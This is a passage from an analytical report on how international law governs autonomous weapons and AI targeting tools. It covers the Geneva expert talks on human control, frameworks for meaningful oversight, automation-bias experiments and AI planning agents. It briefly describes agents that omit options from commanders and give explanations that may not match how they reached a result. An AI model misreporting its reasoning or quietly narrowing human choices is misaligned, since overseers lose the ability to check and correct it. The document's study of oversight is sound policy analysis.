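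A judgment from the EU's Court of Justice would settle some of the legal questions. A case about the border police would be a good test, because the court would have to decide whether their purpose was exclusively national security and whether the contractor's involvement mattered. The ruling would bind EU countries but not the other parties to the Council of Europe's convention.

The fear of abuse can be partly tested with facts. Without revealing secrets, each government could publish how many systems it had exempted, under which clause and for which type of agency. The critics' worry about self-judged claims would look exaggerated if police forces rarely appeared on these lists for several years and independent inspectors confirmed the figures. A narrower exemption would be hard to oppose, however, if border agencies appeared every year.

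Future ratifications would test the argument that leaving out defence brings in countries that would otherwise refuse to join. Governments could make that case if the United States, Israel and other military powers outside the EU joined, but the exemption would have gained very little if almost all the parties were EU countries, which already have to follow the AI Act.

Whether armies need further rules depends mainly on how much existing law already requires of them. Exempting the software from civilian AI law does limited harm if IHL requires a person to examine the contractor's list of targets before an attack, but it leaves a serious gap if IHL allows the army to attack everything on the list unexamined.

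## Whether the law of war already requires human control

The main treaties on the law of war never mention human control of weapons, so governments disagree about what the rules on attacks imply. If those rules require people to control a weapon's effects, an army that releases a swarm over a town without such control is already breaking the law. The army has much more freedom in how it combines people and software if the rules require only an honest judgement before launch.

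### The legal positions

The ICRC holds that existing law requires humans to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of each attack. It stated this position to the Geneva experts on 1 September 2026, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript that is not an official record. The ICRC derives this duty from rules that require users to be able to anticipate, direct and limit what their weapons do. It doesn't claim that anyone must directly control the weapon itself.

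Some supporters of human control rely less on existing law. Austria insists that humans must always remain in control of autonomous weapons, but it also wants a protocol because governments need "legal clarity", which suggests that the present rules aren't clear enough. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that Pakistan argued in March 2026 that states should stop asking whether the words already appear in the law and ask whether the proposed safeguards can meet this century's problems. That argument supports making a rule even if existing law doesn't require human control.

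According to the United Nations transcript, the United States regards control and human judgement as "components of IHL [international humanitarian law] compliance" that "are not and should not be legal rules or standards". It accepts that the law requires people to make certain judgements in good faith, using the information they have at the time. But it denies that anyone must specifically determine that a use of a weapon will be lawful, and says doing so is not always practically possible.

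Türkiye also argued that no customary duty of human control can exist yet, because state practice on autonomous weapons is still forming. Customary law consists of unwritten rules that bind states because states follow them consistently and believe they must. This argument is a good reply to anyone who claims that human control is a separate duty, one that an army could break while obeying every other rule. It is less effective against the ICRC, which is interpreting existing rules. Those rules can imply a requirement that no treaty states. For example, no treaty requires gunners to know the range of their guns, but they can hardly aim at a military objective without knowing it.

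Israel's reservation is mostly about wording. Israel objects to "human judgement and control" as a single concept because the phrase could be read to mean that someone must control the weapon throughout its operation. In its view, people can also exercise judgement when they design a system, set its limits, plan a mission or activate the weapon.

The phrase "human control" settles little by itself. At a September meeting to prepare the Review Conference, Russia called human control an important element in ensuring compliance with the law, but said that each state should choose the form and method (the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

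### What the rules on attacks demand

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I sets out the rules on precautions and addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. They cannot transfer that duty to a drone, because the law binds states, parties to a conflict and individuals. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but it accepts that precautions and proportionality apply to every attack with an autonomous weapon.

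The wording supports the American position on timing. Proportionality compares the harm an attacker expects with the advantage the attacker anticipates, so the law judges commanders by what they could foresee, as Singapore argued in the talks. A commander who sends the hunting munition into an empty desert for ten minutes can make that comparison before launch. Article 57 does not explicitly require a person to look at each vehicle before the munition dives.

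The ICRC has the better argument about limiting a weapon's effects. The protocol also prohibits attacks with weapons whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. A commander can't satisfy that rule just by thinking carefully about a munition that might leave its assigned area. The United States told the experts that people must carry out their judgements through direct or indirect control. Given that concession, control over effects looks like a condition of obeying the law, not just a useful habit. The United States would reply that the law regulates the attack but doesn't prescribe a particular set of controls.

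The hardest provision to apply is the duty to cancel or suspend an attack "if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or the harm would be excessive. It doesn't specify who has to notice. If nobody is watching the munition and its radio link has failed, no one can find out that the attack should be stopped.

To close this gap, Ireland proposed text that would have required people to keep both the necessary judgement and the capacity to act on it throughout the weapon's operation. Ireland feared that a single decision before launch would otherwise substitute for human judgement indefinitely. Singapore objected that this amounted to constant control, and that no person could usefully intervene when an air-defence system has seconds to respond.

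Artillery suggests an answer between the two. Firing a shell is not unlawful merely because nobody can recall it. But a shell usually lands within a minute or two, while the hunting munition may search for forty minutes. The duty of precaution extends to the choice of weapon, so a commander attacking over a town would need a good reason to use a munition without a working radio link if a version with one were available. The law therefore seems to require continuing human control where it is feasible and would reduce the danger to civilians. This requirement is weaker than Ireland's proposal but stronger than treating control as optional.

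The same reasoning applies to a list of targets from decision-support software. If a headquarters has two days to examine 300 vehicles, attacking them all unexamined would be hard to reconcile with a duty to do everything feasible to verify targets. An officer need not look at every image, since another sensor might be more reliable. But someone must have good grounds for believing that the targets are lawful, and their presence on the list is not enough if nobody knows how often the software is wrong.

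### How the Geneva wording changed

The experts spent nearly three years trying to put this disagreement into words. Their December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), stated that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed for the use and effects of autonomous weapons to be lawful. Sweden later reminded the group that this phrase was already a concession by states that had wanted "meaningful human control".

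In 2025 the campaign group Article 36 had described such phrases as shorthand that more specific obligations must fill out, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. The December draft did some of that work by listing measures that states should take:

- Keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations.
- Limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks the weapon can make by itself.
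- Prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention.
- Make sure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can disable or destroy itself.
- Confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

In March 2026 the United States proposed replacing "human control" with "good faith human judgement and care". Varella reports that many delegations considered this too weak. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, dates the draft report to 7 July 2026. The draft kept human judgement and control and the first four measures, but dropped the restriction to a perimeter and military objects.

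Then the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, suggested reversing the phrase to "control and human judgment". He said several delegations found it ambiguous to put "human" directly before "control". The United States welcomed the change because armies have used automated controls for decades. Portugal objected that control must be human too, and warned that the new order could suggest control without a human in the loop. Britain replied that human mechanisms are only one part of the control an army needs.

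On the British view, using software to keep the hunting munition inside its box is a measure of control that gives effect to a human judgement about where the munition may search. A critic would worry that the same argument could eventually cover software that chooses the box. In den Bosch tried to prevent this by adding that humans exercise the control, "directly or indirectly", provided they determine that the use complies with the law. The United States objected to that condition.

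Delegations also disagreed on whether the measures were minimum requirements or options to choose from. The ICRC considered all of them necessary and pointed out that they set no maximum area or duration. Canada, South Korea and Türkiye saw them as examples. The United States doubted that every lawful use would need a ban on self-modification or a means of deactivation.

In den Bosch proposed deleting the limit on the number of attacks, since the text already limited the scale of an operation. Stop Killer Robots thought that a system able to make unlimited attacks would be neither lawful nor acceptable. Italy supported the deletion because it feared that the limit would lead to more systems. For example, if each drone in the brigade's swarm may attack only one tank, the brigade can send more drones.

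The group adopted its report by consensus, officially on Friday 4 September, although the meeting ran into the early hours of the 5th after the chair suggested stopping the clock. According to In den Bosch, the report requires "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict.

This did not resolve the legal dispute. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said hours before the adoption that every "must" in the text reflects existing obligations and applies to each state only so far as that state already has them. It added that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard. A week later the United States praised the group for explaining "the necessity for control and human judgment" in upholding compliance. The phrase is notable because the United States denies that control and human judgment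 are legal standards, though it can still say that only the underlying rules are binding.

### Which weapons the report covers

The December draft described an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Governments had earlier disagreed over whether a weapon must perform all three tasks to meet the definition, but by September they were arguing mainly about what "can" meant and which weapons to exclude.

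Israel and Greece preferred "to identify, select and engage", which ties the definition more closely to what a system is for. Britain, Norway and others wanted "can". Before the adoption, In den Bosch recorded that the characterisation depends on what a system "is capable of" doing, regardless of what its designers intended or what its main function is. A manufacturer therefore can't exclude a drone from the definition by marketing it as a reconnaissance aircraft.

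Delegations also argued about the word "lethal". Belgium and Denmark feared that adding "with lethal force" would exclude weapons that should be covered. The characterisation partly addresses this concern by including weapons used without causing death, for example to destroy equipment.

The main exclusion applies when the people planning or carrying out an attack have determined a specific target or group of targets. A drone such as the Altius, which can run a whole mission by itself, would therefore seem to fall outside the characterisation when an operator picks the truck it will hit. The hunting munition remains covered because its operator chooses only a category of vehicle and the munition selects the individual vehicle.

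Brazil wanted to narrow the exclusion to attacks where people had also determined the circumstances. Otherwise, an operator could give a drone one car's number plate, and the drone could find that car hours later outside a school without counting as autonomous. Israel replied that the human has already made the critical judgement by choosing the car. Singapore objected that nobody can determine the weather or an enemy's reactions in advance, and suggested that people should instead take anticipated circumstances into account.

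It is still unclear whether the brigade's tanks count as a specific group once they scatter. Norway gave a convoy of enemy tanks on a particular road as an example of a specific group, because the tanks are together in space and time. In den Bosch, the chair, put more weight on whether people had identified the formation themselves. Norway's reasoning suggests that the group may cease to exist when the tanks scatter, while In den Bosch's could support treating them as the same group. The Pentagon's directive has the same ambiguity.

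### What the experts removed

The report also omitted much of what earlier drafts had required of weapons before they reach a battlefield. In January, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) complained that the chair's text had dropped the requirement that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC's August working paper shows that the July draft contained it again. On 3 September the chair kept an amended version, although he acknowledged that some delegations did not consider these agreed legal terms (United Nations). The report that the group adopted a day and a half later left it out. Brazil complained that all previous versions had included these references, but the December text had not.

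The table draws on the December text, the ICRC's description of the July draft, and accounts of the final report by governments and Human Rights Watch.

| What the report lost | What this changes in practice |
|---|---|
| Design and development | The text has less to say to an engineer who leaves out an off-switch. It mainly concerns the army that later uses the weapon. |
| The duty not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer unlawful autonomous weapons | A government can export such a weapon without going against this text, though other law may forbid the sale. |
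| Predictability | Testers have no agreed instruction to show that the weapon behaves as expected in new surroundings. |
| Reliability | Nobody has to show that it works consistently, even if its average error rate looks good. |
| Traceability | The text does not call for records that would show why a swarm attacked a row of tractors. |
| Explainability | A commander may know how often the software fails without knowing what makes it fail. |
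| Ethical considerations | The chain of command need only ask whether an attack is lawful. |
| International law beyond armed conflict | The text gives less help to people whom police target with the same weapon in peacetime. |
| Agreed rules on reviewing modified weapons | If an army retrains the hunting munition to attack pickup trucks, governments can disagree about whether it needs a new legal review. |

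Several of these losses are smaller than they look. In den Bosch said the report still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. That covers part of what predictability and explainability were meant to achieve, but understanding what a weapon will probably do doesn't mean being able to reconstruct what it did. Human Rights Watch says the report refers only to IHL, but the chair's phrase, "international law applicable in armed conflict", is somewhat broader because human rights law also applies in war.

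The prohibitions became weaker too. The December draft prohibited autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise cannot comply with IHL. It separately prohibited using a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. Brazil complained that the final report diluted the prohibitions and failed to recognise the one on unforeseeable or unlimited effects. Human Rights Watch counts the remaining restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with the law among the report's positive elements.

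The report is non-binding, so the deletions do not repeal any existing rule. A commander who uses a weapon whose effects nobody can limit still breaks the law. But the deletions make it harder to cite the report as proof that governments agree on what that law requires. France welcomed the report but also wanted further work on limits on a system changing its own mission parameters, on testing, and on how accountability would work in practice.

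### The Review Conference

The report recommended that the Review Conference endorse its elements and decide by consensus how the group should continue. In September, governments were already divided over the next step. Austria argued that another mandate for discussion would solve nothing, and Brazil called such a mandate unacceptable. India wanted more time to deliberate and to compare how countries were applying the agreed elements. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions. The United States favoured several years of work, with more sessions each year and subgroups on legal and technical questions.

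Press accounts conflict on where France, Germany and Britain stood in November. Their September statements show that all three wanted the group to continue. Only France explicitly supported a mandate to negotiate, and it offered to work towards a different mandate if others disagreed. Germany spoke of "advancing and deepening" work on a meaningful instrument. Britain wanted a new mandate that could command broad support. None of the three insisted in those statements on a legally binding result.

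The conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Russia's demand about observers held up the agenda on the first day. The main choice was between the chair's plan to negotiate a binding protocol and the American plan for five years of work on a non-binding instrument. The parties adopted neither and instead gave the experts 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument. They avoided the word "negotiate" and left the instrument's legal status open.

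Treaty supporters had wanted "negotiate" because it would have committed governments to bargaining over an agreed text. Under "elaborate", a government can take part without accepting that a treaty should follow, although a treaty is still possible. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which it adopted in 2024. The consensus rule matters more than the verb, since Russia or the United States could block a binding protocol under either mandate.

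### What would settle the question

A binding protocol would give the countries that joined it the clearest answer, if it stated which forms of control they must maintain. Another report like September's would not be enough, because Türkiye could again attach its own interpretation and the ICRC could again describe the measures as a minimum that existing law requires.

State practice could settle the matter more slowly. The ICRC says the measures already reflect how armies use weapons, including their autonomous ones. If so, exchanges of information like those that India and the United States propose could produce useful evidence. For a customary rule to form, armies would also have to follow the measures because they believed the law required it. Türkiye says it supports human control only as policy. International lawyers generally accept that a customary rule does not bind a state that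 consistently objected while the rule was forming. The American and Turkish statements in Geneva may therefore exempt both countries from the rule even if every other state comes to accept it.

A court could rule sooner. The UN General Assembly can vote to ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, without the consensus that the Geneva talks require. It did this for nuclear weapons in 1994. In 1996 the court confirmed that humanitarian law applies to future weapons as well as past ones, but could not decide whether a state might lawfully use nuclear weapons when its survival was at stake. An opinion on autonomous weapons might be just as inconclusive on the hard cases, and it would not be binding. A war-crimes court could convict a particular commander, but only if prosecutors proved a crime, and an acquittal would not show that the commander had kept enough control.

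## What meaningful human oversight requires

A court deciding whether a commander kept enough control over a weapon would need a test. The conditions behind terms such as "meaningful" and "appropriate" control matter more than the wording diplomats argue over, and an inspector could check those conditions.

### Where the phrase came from

Campaigners began to call for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks in 2013. Article 36 (2016), the British group that coined the phrase, explained it to diplomats in Geneva with two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts them to, without understanding the situation, isn't really in control. The group concluded that human control is necessary and must be substantial.

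Article 36 also worried that a commander could treat a week of autonomous hunting for targets across a province as a single attack. The law of war requires a judgement about each attack, but one attack can include several strikes, so one judgement would then cover the whole week. The group wanted to keep attacks small enough for a commander to assess the danger to civilians.

Critics say the phrase is too vague to apply. Article 36 replied that any other adjective would be just as vague until governments defined the control they wanted. That's true, but it only shows that the rival phrases have the same fault. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) thought the ambiguity was constructive because it made discussion easier, though they agreed that the phrase needed content. A better reply is that the law of war already depends on words such as "feasible" and "excessive", which soldiers learn to apply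 from manuals, training and examples. Soldiers could learn to apply "meaningful" in the same way if somebody supplied the detail.

### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) is the best-known attempt to define such control. The two philosophers started from a theory of when people are responsible for their own actions. They concluded that a system is under meaningful human control only if it meets two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

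A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts on which those reasons depend. It must do so in hypothetical situations as well as actual ones. If children were inside the target building, for example, the system would have to detect them and, if their presence would change the commander's mind, change its behaviour accordingly. A good record therefore does not prove that a system meets the condition. In one example, software learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs without error, but it relied on the snow in most of the wolf photographs and would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf.

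Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must understand that others may rightly blame them for those effects.

The hunting munition from the American example could meet the tracing condition but fail the tracking condition. Suppose it can't recognise surrender. The commander knows this, accepts responsibility and launches it over a plain where the enemy seems determined to fight. One tank crew stops, climbs out and stands beside the tank with raised hands. The commander would have spared them, but the munition attacks anyway. Tracing succeeds because the commander understood the weapon and accepted responsibility for it, but tracking fails because the surrender did not change what the munition did.

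Suppose engineers fix the problem, and the new munition reliably breaks off its attack when a crew surrenders in daylight. The programmers know it fails at dusk but assume commanders will allow for this. The commanders accept responsibility but think it works at any hour. On a daytime mission, the munition tracks the commander's reasons, but tracing fails because nobody both understands its limits and feels responsible for its use.

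Meeting both conditions does not make an attack lawful. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may have meaningful control of it and therefore be guilty. They also leave open whose reasons a system should track. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) aims to resolve a further ambiguity so that designers can apply the idea more easily, but an inspector would still need something more concrete to look for.

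### Three kinds of control

A joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC is more practical. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, divide the available measures into three kinds:

- Controls on the weapon limit its targets, its area and time of operation, and the size of its effects. They also include fail-safes that disable it if it leaves its area.
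- Controls on the environment keep civilians away from the weapon, through exclusion zones, barriers and warnings, or by using it only where there are none.
- Controls on the interaction between human and machine let a person supervise the weapon, veto an attack or switch the weapon off.

Armies need to combine these measures because an enemy can defeat some of them. Jamming, for example, can cut the link between an operator and a drone, so an operator's veto can't be the only safeguard. The study's participants worked through fictional attacks on land, at sea and in the air, and found that no single combination suited every attack. In each one, though, the user needed reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects and had to exercise judgement over the use of force.

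Supervision also takes a lot of people. The study cites a formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke that calls for one person per vehicle, one per payload and one safety officer. A swarm of 20 drones with one payload each would need 41 people. Drones that mostly fly themselves may need fewer, but one operator can't watch 20 drones, 20 possible targets and everyone nearby. A commander who sends a swarm therefore relies mainly on limits set before launch.

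### When limits can replace approval of each attack

One approval can cover several strikes if they are similar enough to assess together, as the ICRC requires. Strikes by a munition that targets only tanks come close to meeting this condition, except when a crew surrenders.

Limiting the area and duration of a munition's search reduces the number of surprises. Suppose that civilian vehicles turn up at random, at the same rate across the search area. The expected number of encounters is then proportional to the area multiplied by the time, so a search of 25 square kilometres for 10 minutes would meet one-sixteenth as many vehicles, on average, as a search of 100 square kilometres for 40 minutes. In practice, civilians do not move at random, and a column of refugees could arrive in the first minute. Terrain also matters. Article 36 points out that a commander may understand a large area of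 sea better than a small area of land.

A limit on the number of attacks caps the total harm and forces someone to make a new decision before attacking again. If a munition can hit only one vehicle, the commander can look at the result before launching another.

These limits work well together in an empty desert, but they are a poor substitute for individual approval in three situations. The first is an attack on objects that are military only because of their current use, such as the ICRC's example of a bus full of soldiers. The second is an attack in a town, where even a single strike might kill too many people. The third is an attack on people, because a smaller area can still contain people who aren't fighters, and a soldier can surrender before even a short time limit expires. Boulanin and colleagues concluded that weapons used against people would probably need human supervision or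 direct human control in all circumstances.

### What an approving officer needs

When limits are not enough, an officer has to approve each attack. This approval protects civilians only if the officer would probably refuse an unlawful target. The officer must therefore be able to discover that something is wrong, and a refusal must have an effect. Five conditions follow from this.

| The officer needs | Otherwise | An inspector could check |
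|---|---|---|
| Evidence independent of the machine's recommendation | The officer repeats the machine's mistake | Which sources the officer opened, and whether the software used the same ones |
| Enough time | The evidence goes unread | The number of cases per shift and the time spent on each |
| Knowledge of the system's error rates | The officer cannot tell when to be suspicious | Test results for similar places, weather and targets |
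| Authority to refuse without penalty | The officer approves doubtful cases to stay out of trouble | Whether officers have refused, and what happened to them |
| A working means to stop the attack | A refusal changes nothing | Drills, including drills with a jammed radio |

An officer who has all of this may still suffer from automation bias, which takes two forms. People may follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, or they may overlook a danger because the machine has not raised an alarm. Even diligent users can develop this bias. If software is right 99 times out of 100, its users learn that checking it is usually a waste of time, and they may check less carefully the one time it is wrong.

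Warning people about the bias probably won't eliminate it, but designers can make it less harmful. The software could hide its recommendation until the officer has recorded an independent view. Boulanin and colleagues suggest showing how accurate each piece of information is likely to be, and training operators to recognise unusual cases. Afina reports in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* that participants in exercises run by the UN's disarmament research institute in 2025 also considered user interfaces important for accountability. An army could test its officers by planting known false targets in exercises and counting how many they approve.

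Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets requirements for civilian AI that are similar to some of these conditions. Companies that supply high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Suppliers must enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

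Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum time for a decision and does not generally require independent evidence. It comes closest to requiring such evidence for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can waive the second check for police and border agencies if they consider it disproportionate. The Act does not cover the same software when an army uses it exclusively to find people to attack.

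Armed forces could copy much of Article 14, but two parts need changing. The article aims to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but a weapon is meant to harm its target, so a military version would need to state whom it protects. The article also calls for a stop control that brings the system to a halt in a safe state, but stopping some military systems is dangerous. A drone that shuts down in mid-air will fall and could hit a house, and a ship that switches off its missile defences during an attack may sink.

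The five conditions still leave some vagueness. Somebody has to decide how much time is enough and which error rate is too high, and the answers will differ depending on whether the target is a missile or a person. But an army can put its answers in writing, and an inspector can compare them with the army's records.

### A ship under missile attack

The missile in the case against a treaty appears 20 kilometres from a warship, flying just above the waves, and will hit the ship in about 29 seconds. Suppose the ship's software takes four seconds to establish the missile's track, and the ship has to fire before the missile is 10 kilometres away to leave time for a second shot. The missile reaches that distance about 14 seconds after it appears, so the crew has about ten seconds to decide. An officer might be able to approve a shot at one missile in that time, but if six arrive together, the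 officer will have less than two seconds for each.

The crew therefore has to make the important decisions earlier. A sensible arrangement might look like this:

| Who | Authorises what | When | On what information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence ministry | Putting the system into service | Years before | A legal review, and tests against decoys, friendly aircraft and several missiles at once |
| Fleet commander | Using automatic fire in a defined area, against a defined type of target | Days or hours before | The enemy's missiles, shipping lanes and flight routes |
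| Captain | Switching on automatic fire | Minutes before, or earlier if the threat demands it | The current radar picture, the positions of friendly aircraft, and warnings to other ships |
| Watch officer | Letting automatic fire continue, or stopping it | During the attack | Live tracks, identification signals and fault alarms |

Nobody approves individual shots, but limits on the system's use largely serve the same purpose. The system fires only at objects that fly fast and low towards the ship, and few civilian objects do that. The fleet commander chooses the operating area and warns others to keep away. The watch officer can stop the firing if a friendly jet returns unexpectedly.

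This arrangement depends on the ship being in the open sea. In a busy port, stray shells could hit people on shore, and the radar would show many more aircraft and boats. The captain would need to narrow the targets further or switch off automatic fire, unless the danger to the ship justified the greater risk to civilians. The fleet commander's approval for the open sea shouldn't extend to the port.

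### A list of people proposed for attack

Suppose an army is fighting an armed group in a city of 100,000 people, 500 of whom are fighters it may lawfully attack. Software compares people's phone records and movements with those of known members of the group and produces a list of suspects. It finds 90 per cent of the fighters, but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else.

Suppose the software's list contains 450 fighters and 995 civilians. More than two-thirds of the people on it are civilians, yet the supplier can truthfully call the software 99 per cent accurate, because that rate also counts the many civilians it correctly left off the list. A similar problem can arise whenever software searches a large population for a small group. The officer therefore needs to know what share of the listed people are really fighters, as well as the overall accuracy rate.

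If the officer checks the names against the same phone records, most will look convincing, since that is why the software chose them. Independent evidence is much more useful. Suppose a separate source, whose mistakes are unrelated to the software's, confirms nine in ten fighters and wrongly confirms one civilian in twenty. The list shrinks to 405 fighters and about 50 civilians. One person in nine on the list is still a civilian, so the army needs further evidence before it attacks anyone.

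If all this takes 20 minutes a name, one officer would need about twelve working weeks to get through the original list. An officer ordered to finish in an eight-hour day would have 20 seconds for each name.

The decisions should be separate:

| Who | Authorises what | When | On what information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior commander | Using the software to suggest names, and the criteria it applies | Before the first list, and after any major change | Legal advice, and error rates from a verified sample in this city |
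| Intelligence officer | Keeping one person on the list | Days or hours before an attack | The reasons for the suggestion, independent evidence, and anything that points the other way |
| Strike commander, with a legal adviser | Attacking that person in a particular place | Hours or minutes before | The person's current status, who else is there, the expected civilian harm and the military advantage |
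| Weapon operator | Releasing the weapon | Seconds before | A live view that would show a surrender, a mistaken identity or new bystanders |

A name on a target list generated by software is only a proposal. Under Additional Protocol I, an army must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and a high score from the software doesn't remove the doubt. An intelligence officer's approval of a name should also expire, because someone who carried a rifle for an armed group in March may have left it by June.

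If people merely confirm the software's choices, their decision is a formality. Boulanin and colleagues warn that a system that proposes targets for a person to approve without scrutiny is effectively an autonomous weapon "masquerading" as a remote-controlled one.

### When combat is too fast

Many officers will object that they can't do all this in a real war. They are right that nobody can approve every shot for the missile, but the fleet commander and the captain can still control where the system fires and what it fires at. The need for speed is a much weaker excuse for the list of people, because the software gathered its evidence over days or weeks and most of the people listed are not about to attack.

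The difficult cases are in between. Suppose a drone finds a rocket launcher beside a block of flats, and the launcher will drive away in three minutes. A commander who has already studied the district may know enough to decide whether to strike. A commander without that knowledge might have to let the launcher go, and it might then fire on a friendly town. Oversight can therefore put a military at a disadvantage against an enemy that ignores the rules.

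The law allows for urgency, since it requires only feasible precautions. But what is feasible also depends on the army's earlier choices. An army that buys software to produce 1,445 names a day and employs one officer to check them has created its own shortage of time. It could employ more officers or have the software produce fewer names.

### When an AI agent selects the options

Armed forces now want AI to help plan whole operations as well as propose targets. For this they want AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out several steps towards a goal by themselves. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026, *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*). *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support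 Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026) describes a similar system for Brazil's armed forces. Its agents could rank targets by criteria that commanders set, and a person would have to approve any recommendation that affected a weapon.

Human approval comes after the agent has drawn up the options. Suppose that an agent gives a commander three plans for crossing a river, all of which involve shelling a town, and the commander picks the one that would kill the fewest civilians. The best plan would have avoided the town, but the agent never proposed it. The commander therefore could not choose it, despite having time, independent maps and the authority to refuse all three plans.

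Such omissions seem to be common. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models on the first stage of military planning, in which staff work out what the problem is. The researchers, most of whom work for the AI company Scale AI, wrote ten fictional crises and had experts list 1,257 things that a good analysis should contain or avoid. The best model got 62 per cent of them right. Across the models, about 60 per cent of the failures on things an analysis should contain were omissions, and under 2 per cent were incorrect or unsupported statements. The models did worst on judgements that a planner would have to infer because the documents did not state them.

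The test did not include human planners, so it doesn't show that officers would do better. A language model also graded the answers, though it agreed with the experts at least as well as the experts agreed with one another. Even so, the result is a concern for anyone who approves a plan by reading it, because omissions, unlike errors, don't appear in the text. To find them, the officer has to read the source documents. The longest set is 243,000 characters, or roughly 40,000 words, which would take well over two hours to read. The models' summaries were at most 3,000 words. A proper check could therefore use up much of the time that the model saved.

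Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that armies cannot justifiably use language-model agents to combine data or manage battles where lives are at stake, now or in the foreseeable future. She reasons that an agent combining sensor data decides which reports to trust, what its orders mean and when to ask a human for help, and that it changes its approach as it remembers earlier missions. Most of the explanation for why the army struck one truck instead of another will then lie in the agent's choices. She also rejects the idea that people could supervise such agents in real time, because they would need another AI system to keep up.

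Her conclusion is probably too broad. An officer can still check a proposed strike against the original video, whether a person or an agent proposed it, and this protects the people in the truck. Commanders have also always depended on staff to decide what to show them, but they can question a staff officer about a rejected plan and discipline one who lies. An agent can also explain its result, but the explanation may not accurately describe how it reached that result.

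Her argument is most convincing about the agent's power to decide when to consult a person. She notes that even if programmers write rules for this, the language model may have to interpret them. Armies could avoid some of the danger by putting the most important rules outside the model, for example with a separate switch that prevents any weapon from firing until an officer approves the target. They could also have human planners draft at least one option without seeing the agent's work, and give the commander a record of the options the agent rejected.

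Agents also make it harder to know the error rate. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that the usual methods assume a fairly stable system. An agent that keeps memories may behave differently a week after its test, even if its software is unchanged. They recommend treating approval for service as a continuing decision, with evidence that expires. An officer who relies on an agent in June would then need recent evidence of its performance, because its behaviour may have changed since a test in March.

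## Evidence on how well humans supervise targeting systems

It is hard to establish how often officers catch a machine's mistakes. Researchers have measured how people respond to a machine's advice in simulated military tasks, but comparable measurements from real wars do not appear to be public. Evidence from wars consists mainly of leaks, official statements and accounts of accidents.

### Members of the public as reviewers

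Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw a picture of an aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide from its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing, and randomised whether the advice was right.

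People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice, and did so more often if the adviser had supposedly passed extensive tests. Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer 20 per cent of the time after hearing from the algorithm, compared with 25 per cent for people with a modest background and 16 per cent for those with the most. They see this as a sign of overconfidence among beginners. However, the sample included few experts, as only 25 people answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

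Changing an answer isn't always a mistake. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, participants got an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five right, barely better than chance. Someone that unsure has good reason to listen to a well-tested adviser.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much more deference. In their first experiment, 135 people saw eight images in quick succession, each with a symbol marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which it had shown. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they decided whether to fire a missile.

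When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58 per cent of cases, although it had told them that it could make mistakes. Their accuracy fell from 72 per cent to 54 per cent. Random reversals at that rate would have lowered it to about 46 per cent, so participants still had some ability to tell good advice from bad.

The researchers did not intend the task as a model of real targeting. It mostly tests memory, and a real analyst can usually look at the picture again. But an officer who has a few seconds and no other source of information is in a similar position to the participants.

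### Cadets and soldiers as reviewers

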